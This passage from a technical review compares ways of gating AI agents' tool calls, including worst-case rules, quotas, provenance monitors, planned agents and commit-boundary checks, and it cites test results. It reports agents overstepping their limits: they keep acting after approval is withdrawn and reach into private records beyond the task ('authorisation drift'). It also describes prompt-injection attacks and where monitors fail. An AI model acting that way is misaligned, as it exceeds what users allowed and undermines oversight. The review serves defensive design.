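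2. **Strictest control.** For every control that any tool mentions, the algorithm takes the strictest setting. One "deny" outweighs any number of "allows", and a tool that doesn't mention a control has no effect on it. The algorithm also records which policy imposed the setting, so that staff can trace a rejection.
3. **Data-flow composition.** The chain gets the highest classification of any of its tools, or of the data it starts with if that is higher. If one of the tools sends data out, the algorithm rejects the chain when any tool has a transmission ban or when the chain is confidential or above. It also rejects a chain whose tools have no network zone in common.
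4. **Final check.** This step combines the results of steps 2 and 3. If a tool sends data out and the chain's classification is above public, the algorithm rejects the chain if any control on information flow or the organisation's boundary is set to "deny".

The algorithm has two modes, which differ only in one test in step 3. In clearance mode, the default, every tool's classification must be at least as high as the chain's. Since the chain's classification is at least as high as every tool's, all the tools must have the same classification. The test is this strict because an agent may pass the output of one tool to any later tool, so a tool meant for internal data could end up handling confidential data.

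Taint mode skips that test but keeps all the others. A tool with a lower classification may handle confidential data, as long as its output stays confidential. Schneider and colleagues intend clearance mode for regulated settings and taint mode for organisations that control a whole workflow but haven't cleared every tool for the workflow's most sensitive data. In their catalogue of 16 policies, clearance mode blocks 79.2% of pairs and taint mode 42.5%.

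### The refund chain in both modes

The catalogue includes a suitable policy for each step of the refund chain. None of the four has a transmission ban.

| Step | Policy in the catalogue | Classification | Direction | Longest session | Control set to "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the policy page | Wiki Reader | Internal | Internal only | 48 hours | Information flow |
| Query the database | Database Query | Confidential | Internal only | 24 hours | None |
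| Run the script | Code Interpreter | Confidential | Internal only | 12 hours | None |
| Send the email | Email Sender | Internal | Sends data out | 48 hours | Boundary protection |

The database and the script make the chain confidential. In clearance mode, the algorithm rejects it because the wiki reader and the email tool are classified only as internal. In taint mode, that mismatch doesn't matter, but the algorithm still rejects the chain because it is confidential and includes a tool that sends data out.

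Reclassifying the email tool as confidential would not get the chain approved, since the chain would still break the rule against combining confidential data with an outside email. Even without that rule, the final check would reject the chain because the email tool's boundary control is set to "deny". Applied literally, the final check would reject the email tool even on its own, since the tool is classified above public.

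The user did ask for the email, but the algorithm can't take this into account because none of the six parts records who made the request, what it was for or who will receive the data. A one-page summary for the firm's accountant gets the same verdict as the whole customer table for a stranger. The four-class gate would at least refer the decision to a person, but this algorithm rejects the chain. Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness on the grounds that an organisation can correct a policy that is too coarse but can't undo a leak.

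If the finance department removed the email tool from the request, taint mode would allow the other three tools in a session of up to 12 hours. Somebody could then check the draft and send it by hand. Clearance mode would still refuse, because the wiki reader is internal and the other two tools are confidential. It would refuse even though the agent reads the policy page before it has any customer data to leak, because the algorithm ignores the order of the steps.

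The algorithm also relies on each tool's label, regardless of what data the tool will fetch. Schneider and colleagues have a second mechanism that tracks the data during a session, and they illustrate it with a harmless example. An agent reads public documents, queries a public product catalogue, runs a script and posts a summary to Slack. But if these tools had the labels in the paper's tool catalogue, the algorithm would reject the chain in both modes before the session began, because the database tool is labelled confidential even when it fetches public data, and the Slack tool sends data out.

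### Adding a tool

Adding a tool to a chain can tighten the combined policy or leave it unchanged, but never relax it, a property Schneider and colleagues call monotonicity. Adding a value to a set cannot lower its maximum or raise its minimum. A new tool also cannot expand the list of shared network zones or lift a transmission ban that any tool has imposed.

Adding a tool therefore cannot make a rejected chain acceptable. Suppose the finance department added a tool that removes customers' names from the summary before the agent sends it. The email would be safer, but the algorithm would still reject the chain because it would still be confidential and contain an outbound tool.

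A tighter policy doesn't necessarily reduce the harm an agent can do. In taint mode, suppose an organisation adds the catalogue's shell tool to a chain that queries the database and runs a script. The longest allowed session would fall from 12 hours to four, and a transmission ban would apply to the chain. But the agent could also run shell commands, which could delete or damage files inside the organisation.

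Schneider and colleagues argue that monotonicity makes reviews easier, because somebody who has approved a chain needs to assess only the new tool. This is true if the reviewer compares the new tool with the combined policy of the existing chain. Comparing it with each existing tool separately is not enough, as their example of network zones shows:

- Tool 1 may run in zones A and B.
- Tool 2 may run in zones B and C.
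- Tool 3 may run in zones A and C.

Tools 1 and 3 can both run in zone A, tools 1 and 2 in zone B, and tools 2 and 3 in zone C. Every pair passes, but no single zone can run all three tools, so the algorithm rejects the full set.

This chain has no worst step, because whether the three tools share a zone depends on the whole set. If any one of them were removed, the other two would work together. The proof that the two rules agree doesn't apply here, because it relies on the chain's class being the class of one of its steps.

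The final check can cause a failure that no pair of tools reveals, although Schneider and colleagues describe the zone rule as the only way of combining policies that can do so. The check rejects a chain only if it has an outbound tool, a classification above public and a relevant control set to "deny". Three tools in taint mode could meet these conditions together when no two of them do. One sends public data out and sets the boundary control to "restrict", another handles internal data and sends nothing out, and a third handles only public data and sends nothing out, but sets the boundary control to "deny". This can't happen with the tools in the paper's catalogue, because every tool that sends data out has its own boundary control set to "deny".

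## Can a chain do more harm than its worst step?

The worst-case rule rates a chain by its most serious step, which sounds cautious. But the maximum is only a lower bound on the harm a chain can do. As long as no step prevents or undoes the harm from another,

harm(chain) ≥ max(harm(*a*₁), …, harm(*a*ₙ)),

where harm(*a*ᵢ) is the harm that step would do by itself. The formula sets no upper limit. For instance, renaming one internal file is a class 1 action because anyone can rename it back. If an agent wrongly renames 5,000 files, the chain is still class 1, though sorting out the mess could take weeks. A per-step gate that looks only at action classes would let all 5,000 calls through too.

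Pandey and colleagues call the general problem a compositional authorisation failure. They define it as an agent run, or a set of runs, in which every call passes its own check but the whole breaks a policy for the task. Their policy has five requirements. The agent must stay within the user's task, base its disclosures only on information the purpose covers, and avoid outputs that draw on forbidden sources. It must also keep each disclosure, and all of them together, within the user's consent, and use delegated authority only after a fresh check.

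A chain of permitted steps can cause harm even when nobody attacks the agent. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe such failures in ordinary business processes where every component works correctly. They argue from worked examples and report no experiment.

The extra harm can arise in at least four ways.

| How the harm arises | Example | What a gate needs to know |
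|---|---|---|
| Properties combine | An agent reads the customer table, then messages an outsider | How sensitive the data is, and whether any tool sends data out |
| Amounts add up | Three $90 purchases respect a $100 limit on each purchase but break a $250 daily limit | The total so far |
| Order or origin matters | An agent deletes files before backing them up, or emails a file it made from raw customer rows | What happened earlier, and what each file came from |
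| A disclosure depends on something the purpose did not cover | The meeting times an assistant offers depend on why its user is busy | What the assistant would have offered if the reason had been different |

### Properties that combine

A database query and a Slack message may each be harmless alone, but an agent that does both can cause harm because the message may contain what the query returned.

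If a gate gives each tool one score and judges a chain by the highest, it must allow the query and the message together whenever it allows each alone, even if the combination does more harm than either step.

The Most Restrictive Set algorithm does reject the pair, because it separately tracks the highest sensitivity in the chain and whether any tool sends data out, then combines the two.

A per-step gate can apply the same test if it keeps a record of what the agent has read. In one of Schneider and colleagues' examples, an agent queries employees' salaries and then tries to upload a file to a cloud service. Their system allows the query, records that the session now contains confidential data, and blocks the upload. Both rules can therefore catch this kind of harm, as long as the gate checks more than one property.

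### Amounts that add up

In Kurady and colleagues' purchasing example, the largest purchase stays at $90 however many purchases the agent makes, but the total reaches $270 at the third. The Most Restrictive Set algorithm also fails to track the total, because none of the six parts of its tool policies is a counter.

A per-step gate can keep a running total and block the third purchase. A worst-case gate could also add up the purchases, but only if it had all the amounts before the chain began.

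The same problem can arise with information. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent a calendar task in which the user's consent limited how much the agent could disclose in total. The agent used an open model, Qwen3-30B, and did the task 60 times under each of three conditions.

| Check on the agent | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
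| Total disclosure so far | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. Each disclosure fitted the purpose, so there were no grounds for the purpose check to block it. The cumulative check blocked none of the 60 benign runs, but with so few runs the true rate of false refusals could still be almost 5%.

The zero is unsurprising, because the check enforced the same limit that the researchers used to count failures. The experiment shows that a running total works once somebody has stated the limit, but not how common the problem is. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the user's consent, even without a check.

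### Quotas in Agenra

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a gate that can keep this kind of count. In its main example, which resembles the refund chain, an agent reads a private report, extracts the public fields, looks up Alice's address and emails her the result once. The permission to send specifies the action, the recipient, the allowed arguments and a quota, which limits how many times the agent may use the permission and is one by default.

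Before each call, the gate checks two lists of permissions, the user's and the application's. In each list, it looks for the first permission that matches the call and has quota left, and it refuses the call unless both lists have one. If the user allows two emails and the application allows one, the gate refuses the second email. An email to two recipients uses two units of quota.

The gate deducts a unit from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the call fails. A mail server might report an error after sending the message, so restoring the unit could let the agent send it twice. The drawback is that when the message really wasn't sent, the gate wrongly refuses a retry.

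Agenra's quotas count uses, not dollars. Its permissions can also cap the amount in each call, so a quota of two and a cap of $100 would keep total spending to $200 at most. But the gate would then refuse a third purchase even if all three cost $20. A daily budget needs a rule that reads the total itself. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give an example that refuses a transfer when

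amount already spent + amount of this transfer > limit.

Quotas also make a gate harder to reason about. With a maximum, the order of the calls makes no difference, and lowering a tool's class can never block a chain that used to pass. Shivakumar and colleagues show that quotas break both properties. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete file B once, and the next lets it delete file A once. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, the gate uses up the first permission and nothing is left to cover B, so widening the permission has blocked a task that used to work. It also lets the agent delete A twice, once under each permission.

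A cleverer way of choosing permissions would not always help. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent starts with A. The gate has to use up one of them before the agent requests B or C, and if it uses the one that the next call needs, it will refuse a legitimate call.

### When the gate reads the total

A total can become out of date after it is checked. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing checks the total again, and the insurer automatically issues a quote for an account with $285,000 in losses.

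A worst-case gate that decides once, before the chain starts, is especially prone to this problem because it can add up only what is known at that point. A per-step gate can check the total again just before the insurer issues the quote.

Even a last-minute check can fail when several agents share a budget. In Peng and Wu's example, a team has spent nine of its ten daily credits when two agents each request a transfer of one credit from different accounts. Each request is checked against a total of nine, so both transfers pass and the total reaches 11. To prevent this, the gate has to update the total in the same operation as the transfer, or reserve the credit beforehand. Slow human approval creates the same problem, because other transfers can use up the budget while the person decides. Agenra avoids simultaneous checks by processing one call at a time.

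The gate must also add each amount to the right total. If a purchasing limit applies to each supplier but the gate keeps a separate total for each account, an agent could spend twice the limit on a supplier with two accounts without either total exceeding it.

### Order and origin

Backing up files and then deleting the originals is routine maintenance, but deleting them first loses the data. Both chains contain the same two calls, so their worst step is the same. The Most Restrictive Set algorithm can't distinguish them either, because its operations give the same result in any order. A gate can catch the mistake only if it checks what the agent has already done. Agenra has history rules for this purpose, which could, for example, require a review step between reading a document and sending it.

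The origin of data can be harder to check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case very close to the refund chain. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to email that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may use the email tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

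Their monitor records which inputs went into each file. If the agent makes a file from several sources, the monitor treats the file as possibly containing material from any of them. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor checks this record against the user's original restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 80 cases in which only earlier events showed that the next call would break the user's policy. They then removed one part of the monitor at a time.

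| Version of the monitor | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 (86.2%) |
| Without links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 (60.0%) |
| Without the user's policy | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |
| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 of 80 (20.0%) |

Removing the user's policy also raised the number of false alerts from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. General suspicion of sensitive actions worked worse than knowing what the user had forbidden.

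The researchers also used the monitor as a gate. For one agent, it cut the number of hostile runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to six out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The gate blocked any call it could not verify, so when some of the history was missing, the agent finished only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. The 80 test cases came from just 16 templates and the agents used small models, so these rates may not carry over to an office. The larger drop when history was missing is more informative, since a gate can't detect a violation if it lacks the evidence.

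For the refund chain, the gate has to account for what the agent did to the data as well as where the data came from, because a correct one-page summary and a copy of the customer table both come from that table. Agenra relies on a tool that the application trusts to remove private fields. The gate treats that tool's output as public, and an origin rule requires the body of the email to come directly from it, so identical text from anywhere else fails the check.

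In the finance department, the trusted tool could be a fixed script that totals refunds. A script the agent writes for the occasion would be unsuitable, because nobody has checked that it leaves out customers' names. The tool's input matters too. Shivakumar and colleagues found that an agent could satisfy their rule by passing unrelated, untrusted text through the trusted tool and emailing the result, so they needed a second rule requiring the input to come from the report.

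Earlier steps can also change the number that a gate checks. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that has a person review any account with three or more irregularities. An agent finds four. One later step treats two addresses as the same property, another matches an unexplained loss to a known claim, and a third dismisses a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Each decision is reasonable, but together they reduce the count to one, so nobody reviews the account. To catch this, the gate would have to recount the irregularities from the original documents.

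### What the approver can see

Both rules send the refund email to a person, but that person may not know where the attachment came from. Hossain and colleagues tested how much knowing the source helps. In their study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about requests from an agent, and half of the requests broke the user's policy.

| What the volunteers saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved |
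|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's policy and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the steps may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 bad requests whether or not the display linked the steps. Volunteers who expect many bad requests may behave differently from office staff who rarely see one.

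A per-step gate can show the person this history, but a worst-case gate that asks before the chain starts has no history to show.

### Disclosures that depend on a hidden reason

Some misuse of private information can't be identified from a single run, even with a complete record of it. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy, but not why. The assistant reads the user's calendar, which also contains the reasons.

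Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free. In one run, an ordinary meeting fills another slot, and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, a confidential job interview fills that same slot, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both messages offer a free slot, and neither mentions the interview. But if the reason for the busy slot caused the change, the assistant has used information the user did not allow it to use. A colleague who knew this pattern could learn something about the interview from the time offered.

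The policy therefore has to compare runs. Let *r* be the request, *h* the private information that the assistant can read, *D*(*h*) the part that it may use, and *d* what it discloses. For any two runs, the policy requires that

if *r*₁ = *r*₂ and *D*(*h*₁) = *D*(*h*₂), then *d*₁ = *d*₂.

In the example, *D*(*h*) is the list of free and busy slots. It is the same in both runs, so the assistant should have offered the same slot.

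Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this policy. A single run always satisfies the policy, because its disclosure can only be compared with itself. Flagging it would therefore be a false alarm, so the monitor has to let every run through, including both scheduling runs.

A more capable monitor would have the same limit. Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models three times on each of ten versions of the scheduling case. When the models judged one action at a time, eight of them never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked an action in three of 30 trials. When they saw both runs together, eight models flagged the problem every time, and the other flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

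The theorem also limits worst-case gates. They check a whole chain, but a chain is only one run, so it doesn't show what the assistant would have offered if the interview had been an ordinary meeting. A worst-case gate could refuse every message once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, which would stop all leaks of this kind but also every honest proposal for a meeting. The Most Restrictive Set algorithm has the same effect if the calendar is confidential, because it rejects any chain that combines confidential data with an outbound tool.

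By the theorem, a monitor that checks one run at a time can't catch this kind of leak without some false refusals. Such a monitor can still be useful, since real gates already produce some false refusals. The alternative is to compare runs, either in a test beforehand or while the system is in use. Because language models can give different answers to the same request by chance, reliable comparisons need many runs and provide only statistical evidence.

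Pandey and colleagues ran this kind of test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across 80 runs, they found no sign that the hidden reason affected which slots it offered, although the true rate of leaks could be as high as 3.7%. Their first analysis appeared to find a leak, but when they read the messages, they found that their software had detected a difference in wording and that the slots offered were identical.

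The system can also prevent the leak without detecting it. It can write the message in a separate step that receives only the free and busy slots, so the reasons can't affect the choice. This requires an extra run, and the assistant loses any useful information in the reasons. In the refund chain, the step that writes the email could receive only the totals, so no individual customer's details could affect what the accountant reads.

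## What if the later steps are unknown when the first one runs?

The worst-case rule needs the class of every step before the first one runs, but an agent usually chooses its steps as it goes. The refund request mentions an email, so the chain will probably reach class 3. But a request to "sort out last month's refunds" could end in a note to file, a payment or a message to 200 customers. The Most Restrictive Set algorithm runs as the first stage of Schneider and colleagues' system, and they acknowledge that nobody can tell at that point which files will match the agent's search or which service another agent will recommend.

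When the later steps are unknown, a gate can judge the first step as if the agent will later use the worst tool available to it, hold the agent to a plan, raise a security label as the agent accesses data, or delay the check until an action is about to become permanent.

### Assuming the worst tool within reach

Let *T* be the set of tools the agent can use, and let *m*(*t*) be the highest class of any call that tool *t* can make. Whatever the agent does,

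*c*(chain) ≤ max of *m*(*t*) over all tools *t* in *T*.

The gate can compute the right-hand side before the session starts. The bound is never too low if each tool's class correctly accounts for everything the tool can do. For example, a script runner with network access belongs in class 3 because a script could send data out, even if most scripts only do arithmetic.

The bound for the refund chain is 3, which is correct. But the same agent also gets class 3 when somebody asks what the refund policy says about partial refunds, because it could send an email. Nearly every session of an office agent with a mail tool would be class 3. A person would have to approve each one at the start, with little to distinguish the risky sessions from the rest.

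Coding agents do no better. The tool catalogue that Schneider and colleagues used includes 22 tools modelled on those of a production coding agent. One is a shell whose data must stay inside the organisation, and another fetches web pages, which counts as sending data out. If an agent requested all 22, the Most Restrictive Set algorithm would reject the session in both modes.

An organisation can lower the bound by removing tools. Without the mail tool, the refund agent can reach class 2 at most, though somebody then has to send the summary by hand. Removing only the tools that a task doesn't need would be better, but that requires some idea of what the agent will do.

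### Holding the agent to a plan

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent in which a language model writes a complete plan from the user's request before any tool runs. The plan can call tools, fetch stored results, have a second model interpret text, show something to the user, branch on a condition, or repeat steps for each item in a list. An ordinary program then follows the plan exactly. Tool results never go back to the planner, so text an outsider planted in the policy page cannot add a step.

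Before the plan runs, a checker gives every value two labels, one for how confidential it is and one for how far the system can trust it. A result made from several inputs gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among them. With simple ordered levels, a tool call passes only if

- confidentiality of the inputs ≤ the most the tool may receive, and
- trust in the inputs ≥ the least the tool requires.

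The checker rejects the whole plan if any call fails its check, even if that call is on only one of two branches. The worst-case rule can therefore cover choices the agent hasn't made yet, provided the planner includes them in the plan.

In the refund chain, the summary inherits the confidentiality of the customer database, even though a model has condensed the data to one page. If the email tool may receive only internal material, the checker rejects the plan before the agent opens the policy page. The office could raise the tool's limit to confidential, but then the confidentiality check would also pass a plan that attaches the customer table. The refund plan could still fail the trust check, because refund records often contain text that customers typed, and a summary of untrusted text is also untrusted.

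Girrens and Wang ran the agent on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, Slack, travel and banking. Adding the trust-label check cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The check stopped about 53% of trials, typically because a plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input. It also blocked the four attacks, out of 949 attempts, that had still succeeded without it. The fixed plan had apparently already prevented most attacks, although Girrens and Wang say that their attack hardly tests planted text that lies dormant until a later request.

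The agent also never revises its plan. If the refund query returns nothing because partial refunds are in another table, the agent can't query that table unless the plan already includes a branch for it.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, allow steps to be added to the plan at marked points. Their planner starts with only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes an authorisation graph of the expected tool calls and where each sensitive argument may come from. In their example, an agent is booking a conference trip, and a hotel listing contains planted text recommending flight "EVIL-123". The graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search, so the checker blocks the booking when it doesn't find "EVIL-123" in those results.

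Where the next steps depend on what the agent finds, the planner marks a replanning point and lists the tools that may follow. At that point, the planner uses the result to add steps, and a program checks that every new tool is on the list. A worst-case gate could judge the chain by the riskiest tool in the plan or on these lists, which would often be less risky than the riskiest tool the agent can access.

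For the refund chain, the graph could require the recipient to come from the user's request and the body of the email to come from the script's output. This would allow a correct summary but block rows copied straight from the database. A query that returned no rows would no longer end the task, as long as the planner had marked that step for replanning. However, the check covers only where a value comes from. If the graph takes the accountant's address from a staff directory that somebody has tampered with, the false address still passes.

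Replanning matters most when tasks are open-ended. On AgentDyn, a test set of such tasks, GPT-4o completed 53% with no defence and 51% with the authorisation graph, while successful attacks fell from 39% to 2%. CaMeL, an earlier system that turns the request into a fixed program, completed none of the tasks. The completion rate of the smaller GPT-4o-mini fell further, from 50% to 37%. The graph also made AgentDojo tasks take 1.87 times as long. Because the planner now reads text that an outsider may have written, an attacker could steer it towards any tool on the list. If the list includes email, the attacker could reach a class 3 action.

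A plan may also leave out a tool that the task needs. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to answer an email with a file from a cloud drive. The agent has to search the drive first, but the initial plan may not include a search. ToolFence refuses the unplanned call and records it as a proposal. A separate model then judges whether the user's request requires the call. If so, the system adds a grant for that task, with specific arguments and a limited number of uses. The agent has to request the call again, and the normal check runs with the new grant in place. Tool results can supply values for a call but can never create a grant.

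With the Qwen3-max model on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to zero, while completed tasks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a measured subset, tasks took 1.63 times as long. ToolFence did less well against attacks that unfold over many steps, of which 29.4% still succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

ToolFence would treat the refund chain much as the authorisation graph does, since the request specifies the email and the recipient. If the request hadn't mentioned an email, the gate might have approved a class 2 plan for the first three steps. A later grant to send mail would then raise the chain to class 3, and the gate would have to make a new decision halfway through, as a per-step gate would. The more freely a plan can grow, the less of it the first decision covers, even if a person approves the plan.

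### Raising the session label

The runtime stage of Schneider and colleagues' system doesn't predict anything. It keeps a session label and updates it whenever the agent touches data:

new session label = max(old session label, label of the data).

A ban on sending data outside works the same way. Once the agent accesses an item that carries a ban, the ban applies for the rest of the session. This is Weissman's high-water mark again. By the last step, it has reached the same maximum that a worst-case gate would have computed at the start if given a list of the data the agent would read.

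In the example where the agent queries salaries and then tries to upload a file, the session starts as public. The salary records are confidential and carry a ban, and the session takes on both restrictions when the query runs. When the system blocks the upload, it also ends the session, so no other tool can run. If the agent had uploaded a price report before querying the salaries, the upload would have gone through. In another example, the agent loses access to outside services as soon as its first call reads a restricted legal memo.

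The label comes from the data rather than the tool, so the system can also detect when a file reader meant for confidential files opens a restricted one. Checking the tools' policies could not reveal this.

Before each call, the system ends the session if any of these is true:

- The session is under a ban, and the requested tool sends data out.
- The data that the agent is about to access carries a ban, and the session includes a tool that sends data out.
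- The combined policy from the first stage contains a ban, and the requested tool sends data out.

Applied literally, the second test would have stopped the salary query, because the session included an upload tool. In the example, however, the query goes through. Stopping it would mean judging the chain by a step the agent might never take. If the upload is stopped instead, the agent can do all its internal work first.

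The full system rejects the refund chain's set of tools at the first stage, so the chain never reaches this point. If an office used the session label alone, with only the first test, the agent would read the policy page, query the database and run the script. If the customer records carry a ban, the gate would then block the email and end the session. If the records are confidential but carry no ban, nothing would block the email. In both cases, the gate would treat a page of totals the same way as the whole customer table.

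The label also never becomes less restrictive, so unless the office has some way to contain it, a ban added to the session by the refund query in the morning will block an unrelated email that afternoon.

### Deciding at the point of commitment

The fourth approach lets the agent read, calculate and draft, and puts the decisive check at the last moment when the system can still stop an action from taking effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this moment the commit boundary. For the refund email, it comes just before the mail server sends the message.

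At that moment, five things must be true. Suppose the finance manager has approved the email:

1. Her approval still stands.
2. The facts behind it are still current, including the version of the figures she saw.
3. Every earlier step it depends on has finished.
4. The recipient and the text are exactly the ones she approved.
5. Nobody has cancelled the task or closed off the route the agent is using.

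All five must belong to the same approval. To adapt one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, suppose the manager approves an email based on version 7 of the figures. The figures change, she approves an email based on version 8, and then she withdraws the second approval. Her first approval still stands and version 8 is current. A gate that checked these two facts separately could therefore send the version 8 email, which no standing approval covers.

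Real products have had similar flaws. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the tool ran. For instance, one tool showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

An agent could recheck its own authority, but Santos-Grueiro's tests suggest that it often won't. Five models worked through 18 tasks and were told to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through a task, the system withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how many runs the model finished without authority.

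| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has lower totals because its provider's safety filter blocked some of the runs. The first column is a partly unfair measure of the models, because in many runs they could not have discovered the change. But in 14 of the 36 cases, checking the data again would have revealed it, and the four models with complete results still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those.

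A check at the commit boundary stopped every unauthorised change, but this was guaranteed because the same rule defined which changes were unauthorised. The agents' responses to being refused are more informative. In a set of coding tasks, the GPT and two Claude models had 12 runs in which the system silently withdrew permission to publish. After 11 of the refusals, the agent instead published to a test site that had its own approval and was named in the instructions as a fallback. A last-minute refusal doesn't have to waste the agent's work if there is another place it is allowed to put it.

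The check added less than a millisecond to requests that took about 50 milliseconds, not counting time spent waiting for a person. It can be out of date when one service holds the approvals and another performs the action, because the first can issue a single-use reservation that may remain valid briefly after somebody withdraws the approval.

For the refund chain, this approach gives the same result as the per-step rule, except that the person's approval covers only that text and that recipient. But the agent has read the customer records by then, and Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover information that has already leaked. If the office objects to the agent reading those records at all, it has to treat the query as a commitment too and check it before it runs.

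### Half-finished chains

A late refusal can leave earlier changes in place. Suppose the refund agent also marks each refund as "reported" in a shared ledger before it sends the email. If the gate then refuses the email, the ledger is wrong. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) gives two more examples: an agent buys a non-refundable ticket for a trip that somebody then cancels, and an offer letter goes out before the employer has approved the hire, and the employer later denies approval. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that even if the gate was right to stop, the outcome is a failure for the user, who may have lost a deposit that no later action can return.

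An early verdict avoids this problem, but it depends on a guess about the later steps. The gate may refuse a task that would have been harmless, or approve one that then does something unexpected.

Software engineers have a long-standing remedy called a saga, which pairs each step with a second step that reverses it. If something fails, the system runs the reversing steps. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) describes three ways this falls short of a true undo. Other services can see the change until the reversal runs. Some effects, such as a sent email, cannot be reversed. And a reversal restores only an equivalent state, and nothing guarantees that it does so correctly.

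Gates complicate reversal, because a reversal is a separate action with its own permissions, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. A per-step gate that blocked the refund email might also block the correction to the ledger. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) avoids this by making permission for an action include permission to reverse it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents.

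*Atomix* (2026) describes a system that groups steps whose effects must become final together. In its example, an agent books a trip with a refundable hold on a flight, a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee, and a confirmation email. If the flight falls through, the system can release the hold and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't recall the email, so the email must wait until the rest is settled. A group is usually one phase of the work, larger than a single call but smaller than the whole task.

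This suggests that a gate could apply the worst-case rule only to steps that would do harm if the agent completed some and not others. In the refund chain with the ledger, those steps are the ledger update and the email. The gate would decide whether to allow both just before the update, when the summary already exists and the agent knows where to send it. The agent could read the policy page and query the database under per-step checks.

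### When a step's effects are unknown

A step's class may be unclear even when the step itself is known. The refund script belongs in class 1 only if all it does is total the refunds and save a draft. Wu and colleagues' gate, Caper, first runs each shell command in a sandbox and shows the approving model what changed.

In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to update a database by running `make migrate`, but the command also deletes three tables. Claude Code's auto mode let it run. Caper's trial run showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. Caper restored the earlier state, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the harmless part of the update.

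Wu and colleagues also tested Caper on 682 shell tasks from SABER, a set of ordinary programming requests in which an obvious approach causes damage. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems and 19.7% with no approval. But the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% without approval, and it more often declined or stopped to ask the user.

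The trial run appears to be essential. When the approving model only predicted a command's effects from the code, slightly less harm got through than with the observed effects (3.9% of the dangerous tasks with twins), but the model refused as many of the harmless twins as it did with no report. Any gate that has to estimate a step's class before running it may have the same problem.

The added delay and expense were small. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report on effects. The sandbox added roughly half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one, and the price per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

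A trial run delays the point at which a command's effects become permanent, so a deleted file can be recovered until the approver decides. But the approver can't learn from it what later commands will do, and an attacker could spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless.

### Agents that go beyond the authorised steps

A forecast of the chain also depends on the agent taking only the steps that the task needs. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents do this in 648 simulated tasks. Each task had a permitted route that took some effort and a tempting shortcut that broke the limits, with no attacker involved. In one task, the user asked for a follow-up email to a contact and gave the necessary details in the request. Some agents also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

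Cao and colleagues call this authorisation drift, meaning that an agent pursuing the user's goal goes beyond the data, tools, scope or time the task allows. They tested 13 models, and those that completed the most tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of the tasks but drifted in 57.1% of its runs, and it succeeded within the limits in only 39.9%. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without drifting, so drift was rarely necessary.

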